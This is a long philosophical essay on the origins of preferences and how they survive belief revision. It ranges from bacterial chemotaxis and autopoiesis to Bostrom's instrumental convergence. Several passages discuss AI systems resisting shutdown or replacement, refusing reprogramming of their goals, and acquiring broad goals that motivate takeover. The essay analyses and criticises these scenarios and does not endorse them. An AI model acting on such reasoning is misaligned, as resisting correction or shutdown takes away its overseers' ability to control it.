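Maria and Paul both plant sorghum. Paul's total for any crop is exactly two-thirds of Maria's, so they will always make the same choice. Maria has cautious preferences and Paul has pessimistic beliefs, but someone who saw only what they planted couldn't tell which farmer had which.

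Watching them learn doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose they hear a forecast that is three times as likely before a wet year as before a dry one. Maria's probability of a dry year falls to 1/4 and Paul's to 2/5. Because Maria still gives double weight to grain in a dry year, both now count the wet year one and a half times as heavily as the dry one and switch to rice. Paying them for accurate forecasts doesn't help either, if the payment is in grain. With a Brier penalty in grain, both would do best to announce a two-thirds chance of a dry year before hearing the forecast, Paul because he believes it and Maria because grain lost in a dry year matters twice as much to her.

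Hájek and Pettit note that in Jeffrey's decision theory, many different pairs of probabilities and values describe the same agent equally well. The desire-as-belief equation can hold for one pair and fail for another, so whether an agent's desires match its beliefs may depend partly on which pair we pick.

Maria and Paul can still have different minds. If the district filled its grain stores so that nobody would go hungry in a dry year, Maria would have no reason to give a dry year extra weight. She would plant rice, while Paul would stay with sorghum. To use this test, an observer has to know what full grain stores would mean to Maria. With a machine, researchers might instead look inside for a stored probability and a stored weight, and change one at a time. Asking for the probability directly, as Yamin and colleagues do with language models, helps only if the answer is the probability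 that guides the choice.

The test may have no clear result for people. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, a post on an internet forum, argues that human values and beliefs are tangled together by default, and that separating them takes deliberate work. Its example is a man whose colleague questions whether a tool he wants to build would be useful. The man's idea mixes claims about the tool with his liking for the idea because it is his own. Until he separates the two, there may be no fact about how much of his enthusiasm comes from each.

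## Preferences from a system's work of keeping itself going

The first goals in NARS come from its designer or user, but nobody designed a bacterium, and it still swims towards sugar. Some biologists and philosophers think that cases like this show where preferences first come from. Their argument runs:

1. Some systems exist only because they keep renewing the conditions of their own existence.
2. For such a system, some events help it to continue and others endanger it.
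3. It detects some of these events and adjusts itself accordingly.
4. So it has preferences that no designer supplied.

If this works, a kind of maintenance can produce goals, but the system maintains itself rather than its beliefs.

### Systems that produce themselves

Immanuel Kant held that we have to think of organisms as having purposes, because we can't explain them by mechanism alone, but that we can't know what, if anything, lies behind this appearance of purpose. Many later biologists treated purpose as a convenient fiction for describing what natural selection has produced. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that the purposes are real and belong to the organism itself.

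They rely on the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in Santiago in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make and break down components. The components have to do two things:

- They continuously regenerate the network that produces them.
- They make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

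A living cell is the standard example of an autopoietic system. Its metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of the metabolism together. If either failed, the other would soon fail too. A car also burns fuel, but it isn't autopoietic, because a factory makes its engine.

Weber and Varela combine this theory with the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that an organism stays the same only by replacing what it is made of. Unlike a stone, which can keep its atoms indefinitely, an organism dies if it stops exchanging matter with its surroundings. Jonas concluded that an organism's existence is its own achievement. Weber and Varela go further and call self-production "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", whose basic purpose is to maintain the organism's identity.

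That last step needs an argument, because the chemical fact that a cell's activity keeps it in existence doesn't obviously imply that the cell affirms anything.

### The bacterium and the sugar

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles until it points in a random direction, and swims again. As it swims, it compares the current concentration of certain chemicals with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If a sugar is becoming more concentrated, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away. On average, it moves up the gradient even though it can't steer.

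Weber and Varela quote Varela's earlier remark that sucrose has no "food significance" until a bacterium swims up the sucrose gradient and uses the molecule to keep itself going. A chemist can describe how sucrose dissolves and crosses a membrane without mentioning food. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish an organism's *environment*, which is its physical surroundings, from its *world*, which is those surroundings as they matter to its survival. The bacterium's world contains only what attracts or repels it, and most of what happens in its environment makes no difference to it.

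But the swimming bacterium does more than produce itself. If two cells were in water that was slowly running out of sugar, one might carry on as before until it ran too low on fuel and fell apart, while the other detected the decline and swam elsewhere. Both would be autopoietic until the first cell died, because a network either regenerates itself or doesn't. The definition doesn't make plentiful sugar better than scarce sugar for a cell that is surviving on either.

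The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raised this problem in 2005. Bare persistence separates life from death, but it doesn't make one living state better or worse than another. He proposed that the system also needs *adaptivity*, the ability to tell whether it is heading towards the limit of what it can survive, and to change course if it is. Adaptivity gives the third step of the argument its content. The bacterium tumbles differently when sugar is rising than when it is falling, which is at least a simple ranking that guides what it does.

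However, the ranking can differ from what helps the system survive. Some mutant *E. coli* can't digest the sugar galactose but still swim towards it, because the sensor that detects it works independently of the metabolism that would use it. If one end of a dish contains only galactose, the mutants can gather there and starve. Normal *E. coli* also swim towards α-methylaspartate, a chemical that resembles one of their nutrients but is useless to them.

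The mutant swims towards galactose, which does nothing to keep it going. If its preferences are whatever guides its behaviour, then it prefers galactose. If they are instead for whatever keeps it going, it is indifferent to galactose, and its preferences don't explain where it swims.

A defender can answer that the mutant is making a mistake, and that only an account like this one explains how anything so simple could make one. A stone that rolls into a river hasn't made a mistake, because nothing the stone does affects whether it survives. This answer shows that self-maintenance can supply a standard by which the bacterium's behaviour succeeds or fails, but it doesn't show that the bacterium has a preference. For example, a patient would be better off without cigarettes even if he didn't want to give them up.

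### Flames, hurricanes and robots

Few people think that a candle flame or a hurricane has preferences, but both also maintain the conditions they need to continue. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. A hurricane draws in warm, moist air from the sea, and the heat released as the moisture condenses keeps the storm drawing in more.

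Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) discuss such cases in setting out their *organisational account* of biological functions. They say that a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
- That organisation produces and maintains the part.
- The system produces several distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

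A heart meets all three conditions, since it keeps the animal alive, the animal's body builds and repairs it, and the body has many other organs with different jobs. Oxygen and food help maintain an animal, but the animal doesn't produce them, so Mossio and colleagues call them useful rather than functional. By the same reasoning, sugar is useful to the bacterium, while the flagella it swims with have a function. The flame fails the third condition because its many chemicals together form only one structure, so no part of it has its own function.

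This rules out functions in the flame but not goals. Mossio and colleagues hold that a system has goals if it and its own activity depend on each other, even if it has no distinct parts. They identify these goals with the stable states in which the system can exist. This circular dependence also gives the system norms, because the flame has to behave in a certain way or go out. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* concludes that the organisational approach succeeds in explaining biological purpose scientifically. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) disagrees, partly because theories of this kind also apply to non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a chemical helps to produce more of itself.

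Adaptivity is a better way to rule out the flame. As the wax runs out, the flame shrinks and dies, and nothing in it detects the shortage and responds. Likewise, a hurricane doesn't turn back when winds carry it over cold water. A flame does recover its shape after a light draught, but a marble also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, so recovery alone doesn't show adaptivity. The flame therefore satisfies the first two steps of the argument but not the third, although the line between recovering and regulating isn't sharp.

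A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, which looks like regulation, but it doesn't make or repair its own parts, and a designer chose the battery level at which it turns back. Its "preference" for a full battery therefore came from the designer. Being non-organic doesn't in itself disqualify it. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, quote the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, who allows that even a non-organic system could have a good of its own if it reproduced itself.

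A TMS does not keep itself in existence, because the computer would go on running it even if it left contradictions in place. A rabbit does have to correct its beliefs to stay alive, since a false belief about where a fox is can be fatal. But its accurate beliefs then serve the goal of staying alive, which is how the goal-centred view describes the relation between beliefs and goals.

### The salmon

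Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water. They swim upriver on stored energy, spawn, and die, usually within a few weeks. Their bodies closely regulate this process, even though it works against their survival.

Mossio and colleagues admit that, on their account, reproductive organs have no function for the individual animal. In 2009 they suggested that the organs might have a function in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a line of descent or an ecosystem, but conceded that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. The philosopher Craig Delancey had already criticised a similar proposal, arguing that a species has no clear boundary or stable form. He instead defined two kinds of function, one for parts that sustain the organism and another for parts that produce a new one.

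Saborido and colleagues found a way to explain reproductive functions without the larger system. An organism constantly replaces its molecules and may change its shape completely as it develops. If each stage counted as a separate system, nothing would ever maintain itself, because the stage that does the work would never be the stage that benefits. We treat the stages as one system because each passes its organisation to the next through an unbroken material connection. Reproduction connects parent and offspring in the same way. The organisation can therefore outlast the individual, and spawning helps maintain it just as pumping blood does.

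This is an ingenious explanation of why salmon have the organs they do, but it works less well for preferences. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, the same cell is in danger, acts and benefits. A single salmon acts and dies, while the benefit goes to an organisation that spans many generations and never chooses anything.

The answer also brings the account closer to the rival theory it was meant to improve on, which defines a part's function as whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. Mossio and colleagues object that a part's function should depend on what it does now, not on its history. But history easily explains both awkward cases, because salmon that swam upriver left descendants and the mutant bacterium's ancestors could digest galactose.

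### Contraception and a hunger strike

Contraception seems to present the salmon's problem in reverse, because it prevents the organisation from passing to a new generation. A defender can say that it protects the individual, since pregnancy is dangerous and children use up money and sleep. For many people this is a fair description, but it counts the survival of the individual, whereas the defence of the salmon counted the survival of the line. If we may choose between the two after seeing what an organism does, the account will fit almost anything, which was Thornton's complaint about expectations in active inference. Some choices also serve neither kind of survival, as when a man has a vasectomy because he would rather spend his life travelling.

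Mossio and colleagues have a more flexible idea, that an organism can often maintain itself in more than one way. They call each way a *regime* of self-maintenance. People who lose their sight, for example, find other ways to get food and move around. A nose's basic function is to warm and moisten air, but in a society where people wear glasses, it can also have the function of holding them up. A defender might then say that the traveller is maintaining a travelling way of life, one of many that can keep a person going.

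The idea that preferences come from self-maintenance makes it hard to explain someone who dies for a cause, such as a prisoner on hunger strike. Her body goes on regulating itself, so her hunger grows and food smells better every day. She still refuses to eat, and if the authorities don't give in, she dies. If her refusal also comes from self-maintenance, there has to be a self that her death maintains.

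Weber and Varela have the outline of an answer. They deny that an organism's purpose is "mere" survival, and quote Jonas's remark that the question is "duration of what?" They also say that an animal made of many cells doesn't produce itself the way a single cell does, and that its autonomy comes through its "neural identity". On this reading, the prisoner is preserving the person she has become, someone who doesn't abandon her friends and who would be lost if she ate to keep her body alive.

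People do talk about themselves in this way, and it may describe her reasons well. But the identity she is protecting consists largely of what she values, so explaining her preference for the strike by her identity is circular and doesn't show where her preferences came from. Dying also doesn't keep that identity going. It at most prevents her from outliving it.

In *What is Agency?*, Virenque and Mossio (2023) defend a theory of agency based on biological autonomy and discuss two challenges it still faces. The first is explaining how agency is related to evolution, which is the difficulty the salmon raises. The second is explaining how agency develops into cognition, which any account of the hunger striker would have to do.

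### Survival as a means

A robot could also protect itself for a reason unrelated to self-production. If it has been sent to fetch milk, being hit by a bus would probably stop it from completing the task.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalises this. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if its designers gave its survival no value. Bostrom calls the general point *instrumental convergence*. Some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

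Bostrom credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 of "basic drives" in AI systems, "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

We can calculate what survival is worth to such an agent:

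value of surviving = [P(goal | it survives) − P(goal | it doesn't)] × U(goal)

Suppose bringing milk home has a utility of 8. The robot has a 90% chance of doing so if it survives. If it is destroyed, there is a 20% chance that its owner will fetch the milk instead. Survival is then worth (0.9 − 0.2) × 8, or 5.6. If an equally good second robot is available to take over, the milk is just as likely to arrive either way, so survival is worth nothing. If the second robot would succeed 95% of the time, the value is −0.4, and the first robot has a slight reason to let itself be replaced.

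Weber and Varela start with a system that keeps itself going and try to derive its preferences. Bostrom instead starts with U(goal) and derives a reason to keep going, so his argument can't explain where the first preferences came from. He also differs on what should survive. Software can be copied, so an agent may care little about any particular copy of itself as long as something with the same goals remains.

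A machine's resistance to being switched off wouldn't by itself show which explanation was right. Offering to replace it with a machine better at getting the milk would be more informative. If it wanted only the milk and believed the offer, it would have no reason to object. If it still resisted, it might value survival for its own sake, as Bostrom thinks people often do.

### Staying oneself and outgrowing oneself

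In Weaver's account of open-ended intelligence, self-maintenance is one of two drives behind general intelligence. Goertzel calls the drive to remain an individual *individuation* and the drive to outgrow oneself *self-transcendence*. Self-transcendence can turn a system into something its earlier self could not have understood. A bacterium that only sought sugar would show only individuation.

Goertzel describes a chain of systems, each of which turns itself into the next with only a crude idea of what the next will be like. An observer can often say in hindsight what goals such a system was pursuing, but usually can't predict the goals it will have after its next transformation. Similarly, a girl who collects beetles and grows up to be a doctor could not have had at six the aims she has at forty, because she didn't yet have the concepts.

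The drives both help and hinder each other. Only a fairly strong individual can carry out a radical transformation, but the transformation tends to break down the individual. Goertzel accepts this conflict. He says that for anything that is really growing, "Future me is the same as past me" is both true and false. He suggests that such a system should reason about its motives in a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. If removing contradictions were the core of intelligence, the contradiction in these motives would be a fault in the system.

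In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) expects artificial general intelligence to have drives toward both individuation and self-transcendence, as human minds and other biological systems do. But he also says that AIXI, if anyone could build a version of it, might be unimpressive at both. A system could therefore be extremely good at achieving goals without being open-ended.

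The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, is possible under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Goertzel thinks it seems possible only because people in AI usually assume that a system's goals are separate from the system. He argues that an open-ended intelligence would not try to cover the universe with paperclips, because success would destroy it as an individual without turning it into anything greater. He doesn't rule out that someone could build a paperclip maximiser, but he says it would be a "rogue physical process", comparable to an atom bomb, and not a general intelligence.

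The comparison with an atom bomb is hard to accept, because the paperclip maximiser would have to design factories, outwit people who tried to stop it, and solve new problems, none of which a bomb does. By Bostrom's argument, it would also maintain itself for almost its entire existence, turning its own parts into paperclips only when it had no further use for them. Legg and Hutter wouldn't rate it as less intelligent for having a stupid goal, though they would want to know how well it coped with other goals.

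Goertzel's claim is therefore mainly about which systems should count as generally intelligent. He also suggests that the universe may favour open-ended intelligences and so act as an "immune system" against paperclip maximisers. That would be a reassuring prediction about the world, but it depends on a tendency for which he offers no direct evidence.

### What keeps a system going and what it values

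The organisational account explains the heart and the animal in terms of each other. Doyle's TMS would not accept beliefs that supported only each other in this way. Such a circle is possible in a cell because it consists of causes spread over time. Each round of activity produces the materials for the next, and the first round used materials from a parent cell.

But this explains only why the cell exists. It doesn't give the cell, or anyone else, a reason to think that its survival is good. Jonas says that life "says 'Yes!' to itself", and that in wishing to continue it declares itself a value. But a wish to continue is already a preference, so this assumes what the argument was supposed to explain.

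A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. Perhaps self-maintenance supplied only the first preferences, and later ones grew out of them and drifted away, as derived goals do in NARS. A baby cries for milk because she needs it, but forty years later, after learning what prisons are like and whom she can trust, she refuses food. This version doesn't require that her refusal keep anything going. It plausibly explains how preferences first arose without a designer.

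But a system's work of keeping itself going doesn't explain most of what it prefers. A woman might survive equally well as an accountant in Leeds or a fishing guide in Norway, yet care a great deal which she becomes. Her need to survive doesn't explain that preference, just as consistency did not determine which of her beliefs the doctor should give up.

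## Which preferences survive when beliefs are revised

A fishing guide in Norway may grow so fond of her work that she turns down a desk job, partly because she expects that a few years at a desk would make her stop wanting to fish. The desk job wouldn't endanger her life, but it might change her preference. Many writers on AI expect machines to protect their goals in a similar way, whether or not the machines also try to preserve themselves.

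### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Suppose someone offers to reprogram our robot to want a tidy kitchen instead of milk. A robot that no longer wants milk is no more use for getting it than a destroyed one, so our robot has as much reason to refuse as it had to avoid being destroyed. A tidy kitchen doesn't count in favour of accepting, because the robot doesn't want one yet.

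This argument assumes that the robot foresees how the change would affect its behaviour, and that it judges the change by its current goal, not the one it would have afterwards. It also assumes, as with survival, that no equally good robot is ready to take over. The goal must also be a final goal, which the robot pursues for its own sake. Bostrom expects agents to change their subgoals routinely as they learn, just as the robot should stop trying to reach the shop when it hears that the shop has closed.

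He also describes cases where an agent would change even a final goal. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might already have the goal of becoming compassionate. Or storing part of a goal might take resources worth more than that part. If remembering the best brand of milk gains the robot 2 units on one trip in a thousand, the memory is worth 0.002 units per trip, and the robot should drop it if the resources needed to store it are worth more than that.

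*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Suppose a robot deletes its goal of getting milk. The paper argues that the robot never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal once it deletes it. Someone who thinks theft is wrong has a moral reason not to turn herself into a thief, but the paper points out that the argument for goal preservation can't assume that moral facts exist.

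One critic replied that a working machine's goal includes a mechanism that makes the machine choose whatever it predicts will achieve the goal. Such a machine would not delete its goal, for the same reason it would not take any other action that left the kitchen without milk. This prediction seems right for machines of that kind, even if deleting the goal would not be irrational.

### When a goal is about something that doesn't exist

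An agent can protect a goal only if it knows what keeping the goal would involve, and it can lose that knowledge when it revises its beliefs. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. De Blanc imagines an agent that believes in classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum theory that may not mention atoms, it can no longer tell which states of the world would count as achieving its goal.

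A doctor who tried to balance her patients' four humours could cope with learning that humours don't exist, because she was balancing them to make people well and could look for another way to do that. If an agent's final goal turns out to refer to something that doesn't exist, the agent has no further goal to guide its choice of a replacement.

Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensor inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the agent's effects on the world, and an agent that maximises only the signal may tamper with whatever produces it.

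De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Let φ(*t* | *s*) be the probability that state *s* in the new model corresponds to state *t* in the old one. The utility of each new state is then

U<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> φ(*t* | *s*) × U<sub>old</sub>(*t*)

To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions between the old and new models that let each reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. For example, if the agent translates its position from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of a step to the left, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives.

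In de Blanc's test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the program was:

| Position in the new model | Corresponding position in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
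| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which is sensible. But if it had originally wanted to stand in position 2, the same translation would give position 2 a utility of 1 and position 3 a utility of about 0.5. The utility of position 3 would come from how the program measures the match between the two models, not from anything the agent learned about the corridor.

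De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts there is a satisfactory solution. If a new theory only added detail to the old one, the old goal would carry over exactly. But historical changes in physics distorted the earlier picture, and Taylor thinks choosing how to measure the distortion is more a matter of preference than of rationality.

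Preferences sometimes survive a change in belief. One participant in an online debate about AI goals observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that gaining or losing belief in God can greatly change what a person wants. The difference may be that the students' goals weren't about particles, whereas a person who wants to please God can't keep that goal unchanged after concluding that God doesn't exist.

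### Would an intelligent machine doubt its goal?

An agent might also learn that its goal was a mistake. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that an intelligent machine would then doubt the goal. He discusses a story in which programmers tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and the programmers protest. A machine that intelligent would know its reasoning can go wrong, and it would have overwhelming evidence that this plan came from an error. To go ahead with the plan, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing they are not.

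Loosemore thinks a machine that ignored such a large contradiction would probably have ignored many others while it was learning, and so would never have become superintelligent. If it did, he expects it to redesign itself so that a large number of weak constraints influenced every plan.

One early critic imagined that the programmers had defined benevolence by a formula, B001, but wanted B002. The machine could work out that they wanted B002 and still have no reason to switch, because it would judge the switch by B001. Loosemore answered that this only repeated the standard story, which he said his essay had already shown to be incoherent.

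In a later exchange, Loosemore gave the example of a robot gardener whose planning system is certain that it should pick strawberries with a flamethrower. Everything else the robot knows implies that this will turn the strawberries to charcoal. His argument works well here, because the robot has contradictory beliefs about whether the plan will produce strawberries, and it should revise one of them. The machine with the dopamine drip may have no contradictory beliefs. It can believe that the drip maximises B001 and that the programmers wanted something else, and both can be true.

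The result depends on how the machine stores its goal. If "maximise B001" is a target, like the doctor's 79 kg, the protests give the machine no reason to change it. If the goal is to do what the programmers want, and B001 is what the machine currently believes they want, the protests are evidence against that belief. Another commenter noticed that Loosemore assumed a machine that keeps its goals and knowledge in one system, while his opponents assumed one that keeps them separate.

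Even a machine that tries to please its programmers could be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, suggested that the easiest way for such a machine to please them might be to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check its plans with its programmers wouldn't check that one first. This is a good objection if the machine must ask permission, but not if its only goal is to satisfy the programmers.

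### From many values to a few

A mind can change its values without finding any mistake in them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can learn to represent its earlier values as examples of a simpler and broader value. Suppose a doctor tells her patients the truth, asks before examining them and keeps their secrets. She may come to see all three habits as ways of respecting people's choices. This value also covers new cases, such as a patient who refuses a blood transfusion, where it may conflict with her wish to save his life.

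Scientists simplify their beliefs in a similar way, as Newton did when he explained falling apples and the orbits of planets with one law. A theory that is too simple makes false predictions, which experiments can expose. But if the doctor adopts a value that is too simple, she can recognise its results as bad only by using her other values, which she may already have reinterpreted to fit the new one.

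Ngo considers value systematisation the most plausible way for advanced AI systems to acquire broad, harmful goals that give them a reason to take over. One commenter asked why an agent would systematise its values at all, since people with conflicting values often follow whichever feels stronger at the time. Another imagined an agent that cares only about Alice and Bob but tries to improve the whole economy for their sake. Its final goal is still narrow even though its plans are broad. To distinguish it from an agent that had really adopted a broader value, we would have to see what it did when helping the economy no longer helped Alice and Bob.

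### How freely goals can vary

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. This seems to leave little room for learning to change final goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

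The thesis doesn't imply that every goal is reasonable. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be brilliant at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view of belief and desire either. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have desires that outweigh them.

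Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, distinguishes the claim that intelligent agents with strange goals can exist from the stronger claim that building one involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving its goal. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake shouldn't either. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the move from the possibility of such minds to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, because the first doesn't justify the second.

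Taylor rejects both the stronger claim in Arbital's entry and the opposite view, that final goals converge as intelligence increases. According to her *obliqueness thesis*, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. More intelligent agents adopt more accurate ontologies, which changes the goals they can express. They may also notice that they are treating similar cases differently. For example, someone who cares about dogs and sees no important difference between a dog's pain and a pig's may start to care about pigs too.

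A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* makes a related objection to the orthogonality thesis, that some goals don't fit into a very simple model of the world. A bacterium, for example, can't want to prove a theorem. But Bostrom's exceptions already allow for this, and it limits only the goals of simple minds, so an intelligent mind could still want almost anything.

Taylor's stronger argument is that advanced minds may have no separate component that keeps their values fixed while their beliefs change. Her example is *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by letting programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the method can settle on any of a range of probabilities for them. These probabilities resemble values because reasoning doesn't force them to a single answer, yet they still change as the method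 makes them fit its other conclusions. This is only an analogy, since a probability isn't a goal, but it shows how part of a mind could change with further thought without ending up the same in every mind.

*Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025) similarly argues that no single piece of brain, concept or plan makes up a human value. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel a brief warmth without returning to the way they used to spend time together, because the friendship also depended on many habits and expectations. If most human values are like this, it is hard to see how a person could revise her beliefs extensively without changing her values.

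Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values differ in direction by only three degrees, while one commenter guessed sixty. Taylor admits it is unclear what the number would measure.

### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from 2026, goes further. It follows the philosopher Nick Land in arguing that competition favours agents that value intelligence for its own sake, though it doesn't expect such agents to be kind to people. It accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist, but doubts that one would defeat its rivals. Whenever its ontology changed, it would have to work out again what counted as a paperclip, and it would have to refuse improvements that might weaken its devotion. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have to do either.

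These losses matter more the longer the competition lasts. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and the paperclip maximiser loses an extra 1% of its resources each period. After ten periods it has 90% of its rival's resources, and luck could easily decide who wins. After a thousand periods it has less than a twenty-thousandth of them. But the paperclip maximiser may lose almost nothing if it puts off making paperclips, and deciding exactly what they are, until it has won. In the meantime it could study physics and gather resources just as its rival does.

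According to the essay, the strongest objection to its argument is that an agent with a foolish goal might win early and then prevent anyone from competing with it. The essay's reply is that keeping permanent control would take great intelligence. This shows that the winner would have to remain intelligent, but not that it would have to value intelligence for its own sake.

Some commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones win. Others doubted that competition favours intelligence. They argued that ants are very successful without much of it, and that thinking uses energy, so swarms of simple machines that copy themselves quickly might beat more intelligent rivals. Taylor replied that more machines would not help a group with a bad strategy.

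The essay also calls it implausible that a machine could conquer the world without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter answered that the machine could notice this and not care. Most parents who learn that their love for their children came from evolution keep loving them.

### Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the philosopher David Velleman argued that to intend to do something is to believe that you will do it, and that this belief can make itself true because people want to understand what they are doing. If the fishing guide believes that she will go out on Saturday, she would find it puzzling to stay in bed, which gives her an extra motive to go.

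Some self-fulfilling beliefs are not intentions. A man who believes he won't sleep may lie awake because of that belief, but he doesn't intend to. Velleman therefore counts a self-fulfilling belief as an intention only if the person forms it because she wants it to come true.

This makes an intention more like an ordinary belief than the preferred observations in active inference are, since those stay the same when the evidence goes against them. But before the guide decides, she may have no more evidence that she will go fishing than that she will stay at home. Velleman answers that she may believe either, since whichever she believes will come true. She then has to choose between them by what she wants. The theory also relies on her desire to understand herself, so it explains intentions by both beliefs and desires.

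### Preferences in a truth maintenance system

The guide's choice resembles the loop in which Anna minds the shop unless Ben does, and Ben minds it unless Anna does. Doyle's TMS can illustrate how preferences might support each other, since its nodes can stand for desires as well as beliefs. This illustration is not evidence that people or machines store their preferences this way.

Suppose the woman's choice of career consists of two nodes, "I want to be a guide" and "I want to be an accountant", each with the other on its OUT-list. As with Anna and Ben, nothing in the network favours either one. If the TMS marks "I want to be a guide" IN, that preference can last indefinitely, even though the initial choice was arbitrary.

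Suppose she wants to be a guide only because she wants to keep loving fishing, and wants to keep loving fishing only because she wants to be a guide. Neither preference has well-founded support, so the TMS marks both OUT. In a real person, two such preferences might sustain each other for years.

The argument for goal preservation avoids this circularity if "I want milk" is a premise. The premise supports "I want to keep wanting milk" without needing any support in return, so both nodes are IN. The TMS would also accept "I want paperclips" as a premise. It can reject a preference whose only support is circular, but it cannot determine which preferences should be premises.

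### Does stability give a preference authority?

A preference does not seem to gain authority just by surviving every change in a person's beliefs. The members of a cult, for example, might want above all to obey their leader. They believe that his critics are jealous, that former members lie, and that doubt is a test of loyalty, so any objection confirms what they already believe. Their beliefs may be perfectly consistent, and their wish to obey may last for life. Yet few people would say that this wish has more authority than the fishing guide's preference, even though she might change her mind after one bad winter.

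A defender of stability could reply that the members' preference has never faced a real test. In a real test, they would hear from former members they had some reason to trust and check whether the leader can heal the sick, as he claims. This is a better standard because such a test could have changed their minds. If someone obeys the leader because she believes he heals people, and careful checks confirm that he does, she has better grounds for obeying him.

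But a preference doesn't have to depend on any such belief. A member might accept that the leader is a fraud and still want to obey him. Further facts about his powers wouldn't count against her wish, just as facts about fish don't have to count against the guide's love of fishing. Both preferences could survive even the most honest inquiry, so their survival doesn't show that either has authority.

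The origin of a preference may matter more. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that discredits them. For example, a desire for revenge might have lasted because it helped our ancestors survive and have children, which wouldn't show that revenge is good. Dale and Saad think anyone trying to give AI systems the right values has to deal with such arguments.

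But natural selection also explains why parents love their children, and few people think this discredits that love. To treat revenge and parental love differently, we have to point to something besides their origin, such as what they do to the people involved. A cult member can in principle judge her wish to obey in the same way, by asking what it has done to her and her family, but this is hard for her because the cult has taught her to treat her own doubts as disloyalty.
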